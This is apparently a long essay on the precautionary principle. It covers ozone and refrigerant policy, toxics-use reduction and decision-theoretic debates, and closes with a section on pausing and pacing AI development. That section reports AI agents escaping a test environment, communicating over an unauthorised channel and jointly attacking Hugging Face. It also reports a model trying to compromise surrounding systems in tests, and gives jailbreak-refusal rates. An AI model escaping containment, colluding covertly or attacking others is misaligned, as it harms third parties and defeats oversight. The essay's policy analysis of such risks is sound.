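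Developing countries also get longer deadlines and help from a Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Issues for discussion* (2026) reports that TEAP estimated the fund would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026. That is little more than half of the lower estimate, and 28 per cent less than the fund received for the previous three years. A country that accepts a revised schedule may still lack the money to replace its equipment.

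### Ozone and warming

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls. Their concentration in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, measured against levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). According to the 2022 scientific assessment, published by the US agency NOAA and its partners, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

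Recovery is slow because CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average (L in the formula). If all emissions stopped today, about 74 per cent of it would still be there in 30 years (e^(−30/100)).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the treaty is working. The hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 in 2025, but the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring in 2026, because weak weather systems in the lower atmosphere left the winds around the pole unusually strong. Scientists quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that the hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. They expected recovery by the 2070s.

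CFCs also trap heat, so phasing them out helped the climate. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, cites estimates that the original controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050 and that the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, will avert another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. Only about 0.1°C of the benefit from phasing down HFCs will come by 2050, according to *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a summary by the advocacy institute IGSD. These figures depend on a projection of what countries would have emitted without the treaty, so they are less certain than measurements of the gases themselves.

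### Finding the mistakes

The parties can correct a problem only if someone detects it. In 2018, scientists measuring air at remote stations reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. Government reports alone would not have revealed the problem, because the producers weren't reporting the gas.

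HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, is a current example. Atmospheric measurements don't match the emissions countries report. The parties have asked the science and technology panels to investigate, and the treaty's secretariat is assessing possible sites for new monitoring stations.

Detecting an error doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that this exemption assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The higher leak rate and the growth in use together make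 emissions about 19 times what negotiators would have expected from their assumed leak rate and the level of use in 2000 (7.2 × 2.63).

At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11), from about 2066 to around 2073. The length of the delay is more useful than the dates, because the study's 2066 is much later than the 2022 assessment's 2040 for most of the world. In November 2025 the parties discussed these exempt uses but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They can reopen the exemption and have a good reason to do so.

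### Trifluoroacetic acid

HFC-1234yf, which carmakers have put in almost all new cars since 2017, solved most of the warming problem of HFC-134a. Both gases break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries into soil and water. TFA is a PFAS by the broader definitions. Delegates at the 2025 meeting heard that nearly a third of the gases the Protocol controls are too (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

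Researchers led by the University of Bristol used an atmospheric model to compare HFC-134a with the newer refrigerant HFO-1234yf. Technology Networks' *“Climate-Friendly” Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising PFAS Pollution in Europe* reports that global emissions of HFC-134a are still about 22 times higher, but that HFO-1234yf may already produce up to three-quarters as much TFA. That figure assumes a low TFA yield from HFC-134a, in which case each kilogram of HFO-1234yf forms about 16 times as much. The actual yield is uncertain, and the global comparison depends heavily on it. In parts of Europe, the model predicts up to 3.6 times as much TFA from HFO-1234yf as from HFC-134a.

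In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee concluded that TFA should be classified as a presumed human reproductive toxicant, the same class the EU assigns to BPS. The available evidence suggests that TFA has low toxicity at current environmental concentrations, but the evidence has large gaps.

The same agency is preparing an opinion on a general restriction of PFAS. Chemours, which makes HFO-1234yf, supports the car industry's request for a longer transition, according to Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026). The European Partnership for Energy and the Environment, an industry group, commissioned a comparison of three ways to reduce PFAS emissions from refrigerants. The comparison favoured keeping the existing EU rules and doing more to prevent leaks and recycle the gases, according to Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026).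 Like the case for ventilation in the workshop, this least-burden argument depends on the target.

### What Massachusetts achieved without bans

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 also requires firms to review their choices every two years, but it leaves the decision to them. The legislature set a statewide goal of halving toxic waste by 1997, and firms pay fees that support TURI and a technical assistance office. The state can also revise its list of chemicals, and it later added n-propyl bromide, a solvent that some users had adopted to replace more notorious ones.

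The later results looked even better than the early figures Tickner gave to legislators. According to the state programme, firms reduced their use of listed chemicals by 40 per cent, their toxic waste by 71 per cent and their on-site releases by 91 per cent between 1990 and 2005. The figures are adjusted for production, so they don't simply reflect factories making less.

The adjustment doesn't remove other influences. If lower chemical use had been the only change, releases would also have fallen by about 40 per cent. They fell much further, so firms must also have become better at containing or treating what they used. Some of that would have happened anyway, because Congress tightened air pollution law in 1990 and factories across the country already had to publish their releases. The fall in use is smaller but closer to what firms plan for under the Act.

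In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tried to separate the effect of such laws from wider trends by comparing manufacturing plants in fourteen states that had planning laws, including Massachusetts, with plants in other states. The laws reduced toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent, but the effect seemed to disappear after about six years. If that average held in Massachusetts, emissions there would have fallen by a little over half between 1990 and 1995 without the Act, instead of by two-thirds, so the Act made a substantial difference but caused much less than the whole drop.

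One plausible reason the effect fades is that planning reveals savings that firms had overlooked, and they take the easiest ones first. After that, a safer alternative may cost more, and a firm that only has to study it usually won't adopt it. The Montreal Protocol's deadlines kept working past that point because they applied whether or not a substitute saved money. An advantage of the Massachusetts approach is that a firm that picks a poor substitute can drop it at the next review, and the state hasn't required anyone else to adopt it.

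### When nobody can undo the harm

The ozone layer could recover because the damage was gradual and CFCs eventually break down. TFA may not allow a similar correction. Hardly anything in nature breaks it down, and removing it from lakes and groundwater on a large scale isn't practical. If an amount e reaches the water each year and none of it leaves, the total after t years is

e × t.

Halving leaks of HFO-1234yf doubles the time TFA takes to reach any given level in the water, but doesn't prevent it from reaching that level. HFC-134a, the gas that HFO-1234yf replaced, lasts about 14 years in the air on average, so halving its emissions would eventually halve the amount in the atmosphere. If emissions stopped, only about 12 per cent would remain after 30 years. Better leak control is therefore a weaker answer to TFA than to HFC-134a.

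With a harm like this, a review date offers little protection, so assessors have to do more of the comparison before a product spreads. They can insist on tests of both the chemical and what it turns into. Regulators can cap the amount in use until the results arrive, which limits the damage if the ranking is wrong. The case for treating persistence as a disqualifying hazard is also stronger, because a persistent chemical may be widespread by the time somebody finds that it does harm. London and colleagues' standard scoring doesn't treat persistence as disqualifying.

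Keeping HFC-134a until the tests are complete would also be unsafe, since warming can do permanent damage too. When both of the leading options do lasting harm, assessors should go back to the statement of function. All four gases in the table are fluorocarbons, so each change replaced one chemical with a related one. Car air conditioners can also run on carbon dioxide, which needs high-pressure equipment, or on propane, which is flammable. In buildings, shading and natural ventilation, both of which Vietnamese experts recommend, reduce the need for any refrigerant. Propane and high-pressure carbon dioxide can injure people, but engineers already understand those dangers, which end when the equipment is scrapped.

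## Whether comparison avoids paralysis

A carmaker choosing how to cool its cars has no harmless option. HFC-134a, HFO-1234yf, propane and carbon dioxide each carry some danger, and selling cars without air conditioning would endanger some drivers in a heatwave. A prohibitory rule, which forbids any option posing a plausible serious threat, would forbid all five, so Sunstein's paralysis objection applies to it. Under a comparative rule, the carmaker would rank the five and choose one that no other beats. This answers the objection only if such an option always exists.

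### A short proof

If every option on a list poses a plausible serious threat, the prohibitory rule permits none of them. The comparative rule permits every option that no other option on the list beats. If the list is finite and has at least one option, this rule always permits at least one, provided that the ranking has no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The proof starts with any option and, as long as some other option beats the current one, moves to an option that does. These moves can never return to an earlier option, because that would complete a cycle. Since the list is finite, the moves must stop, after at most n − 1 of them if there are n options. They can stop only at an option that nothing beats, and the rule permits that option.

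*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) illustrates the difference between the two rules with limits on arsenic in drinking water. The United States allowed 50 parts per billion, and the government was considering a limit of 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might lead to more than 100 deaths a year. The new one would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. It might also cause deaths, because some households would switch to more contaminated private wells, and because expensive rules make people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Some researchers estimate that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, which would mean almost 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse that estimate, but if it is even plausible, a prohibitory rule forbids both limits.

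Suppose the government could also apply the new limit only to large water systems, where treatment costs each household little. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Deaths a year from arsenic in public supplies | Deaths a year from costs and private wells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (keep 50) | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Limit of 10 everywhere | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Limit of 10 in large systems only | 12 | 6 | 18 |

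Doing nothing, the limit of 10 everywhere, and the limit for large systems all threaten lives, so the prohibitory rule forbids all three. If fewer deaths are better, the limit for large systems is the best option, followed by the limit of 10 everywhere and then doing nothing.

The real figures were much less certain. Sunstein reports three estimates of how much regulatory cost leads to one death: $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. At $200 million a year, the new limit would therefore cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths, leaving aside the wells. If it saved 100 lives, it would be better than doing nothing on all three estimates. If it saved six, it would be better only on the $50 million estimate. The comparative rule shows which figures people need to investigate, though it doesn't settle which are right.

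### What the proof leaves open

The rule may permit too much. Sunstein mentions naval exercises that may harm whales and other marine mammals, where suspending the exercises may leave the navy less prepared for war. If nobody can say which harm is worse, neither option is better than the other and the rule permits both. If no two options on a list are comparable, the rule permits them all, which gives no more guidance than forbidding them all. Adding a new option sometimes resolves this. For example, moving the exercises to waters with fewer marine mammals would be better than the present arrangement if the crews trained just as well there.

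The proof also takes the list as given, so an option is unbeaten only among the options somebody thought of. If the list is endless, there may be no unbeaten option. For example, if officials ignore cost and always prefer less arsenic, a limit of 5 beats 10, 2.5 beats 5, and so on forever. A search for new options can also go on indefinitely, so somebody has to end it, and the rule includes no criterion for when to stop.

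The least bad option may be terrible. If three options would kill 9,000, 8,000 and 7,000 people, the comparative rule selects the third without any sign that something is wrong. A prohibitory rule would at least flag the danger. One sensible way to combine the two rules is to look for more options when the winning one poses a serious threat, and to choose it only if the search fails or delay would do more harm.

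### Thresholds and narrow contexts

Defenders of precaution have also tried to answer Sunstein without ranking every option. In 1997 Swedish fishermen complained that the precautionary principle would stop all fishing. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, replied that such complaints misread the principle, which doesn't require action without particular evidence of a hazard. They suggested that lawmakers specify how much evidence should trigger precaution, or ignore risks whose probability falls below a set level. The second method, called a *de minimis* rule, requires only judging whether the probability is below that level, not calculating it exactly.

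These thresholds deal with far-fetched dangers, such as the possibility that taking tomorrow off might start a world war, but they don't help when there is good evidence of danger on both sides. Steel makes this point in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) and also rejects a later reply by Per Sandin. Sandin argued that when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection, infection is the danger that matters in that context, so precaution favours the drug. Steel answers that nobody has justified leaving resistant bacteria out of the decision. Ignoring them would also confirm Sunstein's suspicion that precaution seems to give clear advice only because people look at one danger at a time.

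Some philosophers argue that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel points out that this works against regulation. Banning a chemical is an action, so harm from the ban would fall under the duty not to cause harm.

### Steel's two tests

Daniel Steel describes the critics' case as a dilemma: weak precaution is too obvious to be useful, and strong precaution recommends against its own measures. His answer begins with what he calls a version of the principle, a statement that a certain kind of harm, supported by a certain level of evidence, justifies a certain kind of precaution. People may choose different versions for different problems, but the measure they adopt has to pass two tests:

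- **Consistency:** the version used to justify the precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that can be consistently recommended, people should prefer the less costly.

The insecticide DDT is a good test case because critics of precaution often cite it. Under one version of the precautionary principle, an activity should be stopped or heavily restricted if there is credible scientific evidence that it does serious harm to people or wildlife. DDT harms wildlife and may harm people, but in some poor countries it is the cheapest and most effective way to control the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

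| Measure | Serious harm it may cause | Consistent? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every use | More deaths from malaria | No | Not compared |
| Ban every use except mosquito control | None known, if farmers have safer pesticides | Yes | Lower |
| Ban every use and pay for equally good mosquito control | None known, if the replacements are safer | Yes | Higher |

There is credible evidence that the first measure would cause deaths, so the version that recommends it also recommends against it. The other two pass, provided that the replacements for DDT don't do comparable harm. Efficiency then favours the second. Governments chose something very similar in the Stockholm Convention of 2001. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) recounts how they banned DDT but allowed countries to register an exception for mosquito control. A country that uses the exception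 must have a plan that includes looking for alternatives.

The third measure would protect wildlife better because it would end all use of DDT. This doesn't count under efficiency, since the version required only a stop or a heavy restriction, and the second measure is a heavy restriction. If the version had required a stop, only the third measure would have qualified. The wording therefore sets the level of protection, and efficiency then works much like the least-burden rule.

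The level of evidence required matters just as much. In the arsenic case, a version of the precautionary principle triggered by any plausible danger would support both adopting and rejecting the limit of 10, since the costs of regulation might also kill people. A version that required well-supported evidence might count the danger from arsenic but not the disputed link between regulatory costs and deaths, and would then support the new limit. People could choose the version that gives the answer they want, but the consistency test stops them from demanding strong evidence of one danger while accepting weak evidence of another.

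Steel's tests may also rule out every precaution. The principle then justifies none of them, which is better than recommending and forbidding the same one. But the authorities still have to choose what to do, even if they only carry on as before, and a comparative rule would identify the least bad option.

### Moving the burden of proof

Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, defends the strong principle that Sunstein attacks, but defines it differently. Under this definition, regulation is the default when an activity poses a serious threat, and the proponent can overcome it by meeting a standard that legislators set. That standard could be looser than zero risk, even a cost-benefit test with the firm doing the analysis. Legislators can also start with measures short of a ban, such as warnings, protection for workers or limits on location.

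Medical licensing is one of Sachs's best examples. All fifty American states forbid people to practise medicine until they prove they are qualified. This reduces the supply of doctors, and the federal government reported that 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals. Lives are therefore at stake whether or not states require licences, yet legislators have had no trouble deciding to require them. Sachs concludes that precaution isn't incoherent just because there are dangers on both sides.

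The example shows that legislators can decide, but not that they did so by relying on the burden of proof. They presumably compared the harm from untrained surgeons with the harm from a shortage of trained ones, and judged the first to be greater. Putting the burden of proof on applicants was then a good way to carry out that decision, because an applicant can prove their training much more easily than the state can prove their incompetence.

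Sachs also argues that cost-benefit analysis can cause paralysis, because a government that must quantify every trade-off before it acts may never act, as the EPA's experience with asbestos suggests. He thinks putting the burden on firms does more to bring out alternatives, and he cites REACH as an example. But he admits that the method needs a proponent to bear that burden. An epidemic has no proponent, and the firm that polluted a site decades ago may no longer exist.

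### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson was one of the co-authors of the 2002 defence. Four years later Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argued that no version of the principle could reasonably guide decisions that might have fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here means bad enough to call for precaution, whether or not anyone dies. His second theorem shows that four conditions contradict each other:

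- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other. The two fatal outcomes must be equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **Archimedes:** some increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome is exactly balanced by a better chance of an ordinary benefit.
- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
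- **Total order:** rank every pair of acts, and if A ranks above B and B above C, rank A above C.

Peterson blamed the contradiction on the first condition. He still thought the principle had some relevance, for instance as a guide to what people should believe.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted the proof but disputed its premises. He noted that Peterson's framework requires decision-makers to know every possible outcome, whereas many of the harms that made people want precaution were unforeseen. When manufacturers adopted CFCs, nobody foresaw that they would destroy ozone. He also argued that people who accept precaution will reject the Archimedes premise, because they regard some outcomes as too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh.

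His third objection is that Peterson's wording of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use method X or method Y. Method Y kills the team if one particular fault is present, and the probability of that fault is 20 per cent. Method X kills the team if any of five other faults is present, each with a probability of 10 per cent. Only one of the six faults can be present. (Boyer-Kassem's example has no numbers.) Under Peterson's condition, the team should use X because 10 per cent is less than 20, even though X has a 50 per cent chance of killing them. If the engineers describe the five faults as one, the team should use Y because 20 per cent is less than 50.

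Boyer-Kassem's objection to Peterson's wording is a good one, but it doesn't show that a better wording would escape the contradiction. He says he has shown only that nobody has proved the principle incoherent, not that it is coherent.

### When the ranking goes round in a circle

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved a stronger result without assuming dominance or requiring that people can rank every pair of options. He also weakened Archimedes, partly because Steel had objected that someone who knows only that outcomes are "good" or "catastrophic" cannot say when two changes balance exactly. Stefánsson assumes only that a large enough ordinary benefit can at least make up for some small increase in the risk of catastrophe. Most people seem to accept this in practice. He gives the example of artificial intelligence research, which most people support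 despite warnings of catastrophe because they expect benefits such as fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses.

He limits the precautionary condition to cases with one possible catastrophe, which avoids the problem of the leaking reactor. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that a difference of at least one percentage point in the risk of catastrophe always decides the matter, and that ten extra units of benefit outweigh any smaller difference.

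| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A (do nothing) | 1.0% | 0 |
| B | 1.4% | 10 |
| C | 1.8% | 20 |
| D | 2.2% | 30 |

B beats A, C beats B and D beats C, because each step adds only 0.4 points of risk and brings ten units of benefit. But D is 1.2 points riskier than A, so A beats D. Something beats every option, and the comparative rule permits none of them. Paralysis has returned, this time through a cycle. (Stefánsson's proof doesn't require the benefit to exceed the added risk at each step. If the two only just balance, the ranking is still inconsistent but some options may remain unbeaten.)

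The cycle arises because the rule ignores each small increase in risk but counts their sum. Giving each option a single score prevents this, because a cycle would require an option to score higher than itself. For example, the score could be the benefit minus a fixed number of units for each point of risk. D wins if that fixed number is below 25, and A wins if it is above 25. The decision-maker then has to accept either that enough benefit can justify the full 1.2 points of risk or that ten units of benefit can't justify even 0.4.

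A defender could instead set a fixed limit on the risk of catastrophe and always prefer an option within the limit to one above it. This avoids cycles, but Stefánsson shows that the rule can allow each of several options while ruling out the whole set. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and a regulator considers five pesticides, each with an independent 0.3 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe. Each pesticide passes, but together they have about a 1.5 per cent chance of causing it (1 − 0.997⁵), which is above the limit. This can happen even if the pesticides don't interact. To be sure of avoiding it, the regulator would have to judge together every pesticide that anyone will ever propose, which is impossible.

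This problem matters in practice because chemicals laws usually have officials decide on one product or use at a time. A regulator could set a limit on total risk and subtract the risk of each approved product from it. That keeps the total acceptable, but pesticides that arrive early may use up the allowance before a better one appears. If approvals expired, the regulator could give the allowance to the better product at renewal.

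How these results affect a comparative rule depends on how it ranks the options. Weighted scoring and the least-harm choice, which takes the lowest risk within a cost limit, accept different premises:

| Premise | Weighted scoring | Least-harm choice |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking has no cycles | Accepts | Accepts |
| Enough ordinary benefit can make up for some extra risk | Accepts | Rejects, within the cost limit |
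| A large enough difference in risk always decides | Rejects | Accepts, within the cost limit |

Neither method accepts all three, so neither falls into Stefánsson's contradiction. But someone using weighted scores must accept a large risk of catastrophe if the benefit is large enough, and someone making the least-harm choice may spend a great deal to remove a tiny risk, as long as the cost stays within the limit. The cost limit also creates a problem like that of the five pesticides, because ten precautions can each be affordable but unaffordable together.

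A comparative rule works even if people can't rank every pair of options. If two harms really are incomparable, both options stay unbeaten and the decision-maker may choose either. But the rankings must not contain cycles, because the proof that at least one option is always permitted depends on this. Assessors who compare options two at a time, as the experts did in the marine paint trial, should therefore check their judgements for cycles.

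### Is this just ordinary decision theory?

A sceptic could object that precaution avoids paralysis by no longer being distinctive. Cost-benefit analysis also chooses an option that no other beats, as does expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The proof works for any ranking without cycles, including one based only on profit. Sunstein anticipated something like this objection. He thought supporters of precaution could sensibly give careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh risks against each other, but called this a "substantial refashioning" of the principle.

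The complaint is right about the logic. Comparison avoids paralysis because of a feature it shares with every consistent way of choosing, and people can't apply "choose the least harmful option" until somebody says how to measure harm. Whatever remains of precaution must lie in how people prepare the comparison, and three parts of that preparation are worth examining.

The first is acting on weaker evidence. This differs less from decision theory than its supporters tend to think. If a measure costs 1 and would certainly prevent a harm of 20, expected utility theory recommends it whenever the harm is more than 5 per cent likely. Acting on weaker evidence differs more from the approach of laws that require proof and officials who wait for it. Steel's most basic requirement, that people avoid decision rules that scientific uncertainty can bring to a halt, is directed at them. An agency that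 must rule out every lighter measure before it can impose a ban is working under a rule of that kind.

Some writers go further and give evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this would distort people's beliefs over time and hold back science. Others reply that regulators can reasonably use a different standard from scientists because they want to avoid harm rather than discover the truth. The objection is persuasive when regulators also compare substitutes, because exaggerating every sign of harm would favour untested chemicals even more. It is safer to estimate each harm as accurately as possible and then decide openly how much caution to apply.

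The burden on the proponent is more distinctive. Decision theory covers what a person should choose given the evidence they already have. It doesn't cover who should have paid for that evidence, or who should lose if there isn't enough. The lead chromate case depended on the answers to those questions. A government could justify the burden in ordinary terms, because firms know their products best and can test them most cheaply. But that is an argument about institutions, which a formula for choosing among options doesn't supply.

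The duty to search for options goes furthest beyond the standard theory, which usually takes the list of options as given. A decision theorist could treat searching as one more option and recommend it when the expected gain exceeds the cost. But whoever pays for the search often isn't the one who gains. Suppose a search would cost a firm 1 unit and has an even chance of finding a method that costs the firm the same to run but spares its neighbours 10 units of harm. The search is worth 5 units to the neighbours and nothing to the firm, so a firm that considers only its own costs won't make it. A duty to search corrects this and also addresses the weakest point in the proof, which is the quality of the list of options.

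These three parts don't amount to a separate theory of rational choice, and they can't tell anyone how much benefit would justify a given risk of catastrophe. Sunstein's criticism therefore stands for anyone who wants the precautionary principle to be a formula that turns uncertain threats into decisions, because the three parts don't supply the ranking of harms that such a formula needs. But they are enough for people who want rules for public decisions, because they can change what governments choose. Two governments could rank harms identically and still make different choices because only one of them required firms to produce evidence and look for substitutes. Sunstein's warning about overlooked dangers applies to both governments, so each comparison should include the harm that the precaution itself might do.

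## Slower deployment and pauses as graded measures for AI

In 2026 the two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted some of their own models, and people in both companies asked for limits on the whole industry. Possible restrictions range from locking one function to banning a class of systems, so the least-burden rule requires asking whether a lighter restriction would protect people well enough. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to this rule when it advises people to "intervene as surgically as possible" against AI's risks.

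That rule needs a risk target, and no authority has set one for advanced AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* only that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Without a target, nobody can say that a measure is enough, but people can still ask what evidence would count for or against it.

The table lists five measures from lightest to heaviest. The order and the comparison with chemicals law are interpretations. The companies and their critics don't present the measures as a graded series.

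| Measure | Example | Main harm it targets | Who bears most of the cost | Sign that it is too light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit one capability to vetted users | Cyber functions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Attackers using the model | Honest users without access | Attackers get round the safeguards |
| Pause some training | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | A model doing damage during training or testing | The developer | Agents get past the new controls |
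| Withhold a release | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Misuse, or unauthorised actions, once customers have the model | Customers and the developer | The model does harm inside the company or speeds up its successor |
| Slow down together | "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's plan | Capabilities outrunning safety work | All developers, and people waiting for benefits | Safety work falls behind even within the limits |
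| Prohibit until conditions are met | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Loss of control over systems that far outperform people | The same people, for longer | Developers evade the ban |

The order is only rough. A long pause in training, for example, may cost a company more than shelving one finished model.

### Restricting users, training and release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out a whole attack when given only a goal. OpenAI tightened its controls before confirming the rating, much as GreenScreen's worst-case score counts a missing result as a hazard. Its further tests had confirmed the rating by 1 September.

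OpenAI chose a narrow restriction for the release. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company would release the model but limit its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then open them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

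In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.915²⁰). This is not a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and other software also screens requests. But it shows that a refusal rate alone can't establish that the restriction is enough. Better evidence would be how often skilled outsiders defeat all the safeguards together, and what they could then do.

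Vetting users does not prevent a model from attacking someone while its developer is still training or testing it. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

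OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until it had isolated its training systems better and gathered evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new rule that gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue.

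The developer bore most of the burden. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol had tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. This was a large improvement on one kind of misbehaviour, though even zero attempts in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. OpenAI was also judging its own evidence while it was losing money and time by waiting.

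Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it disclosed a longer delay, having put off pretraining its next model (the early stage in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

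Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The developer still believes something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could give better evidence, and Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

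In September OpenAI went further and dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Customers went without a more capable model and OpenAI went without the revenue, but the model remained inside the company. Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, expected restraint to work this way in general. He thought research would continue at the same speed while companies kept some new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

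Musk's version could be enough if the danger comes from customers. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI. It also would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a more capable one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. People still directed the work, but withholding a release protects less the faster this success rate rises.

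### Slowing down together

In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked for the means to control the speed of automated AI research. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the letter claims that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. "Pacing" need not mean stopping. One supporter, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car.

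In September 2026, Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei conceded that some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

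Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. That year's models couldn't plan, deceive or break into computers well enough to show how such behaviour arises. Now that models can, he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On his view, then, the value of a delay depends on the safety work done during it.

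His November essay proposes a law requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), officials could extend the wait, and could block training or release if safeguards didn't match a model's capabilities. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, with exemptions for safety and security research.

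Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the voluntary rule's 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposed that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Over those six generations, the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants. The voluntary rule would add 84 days, less than a quarter of that.

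A waiting period does have a useful property. If it takes g days to build a model with the help of the previous one, and the company must first wait w days, a chain of such models can have at most

365 / (g + w)

generations a year. With g at 180 and w at 60, the wait reduces the rate only from about 2 to 1.5. If automation cut g to 10, the same wait would reduce it from 36 to about 5. The restriction is light while progress is slow and becomes heavier as progress speeds up, without anyone having to pass a new rule.

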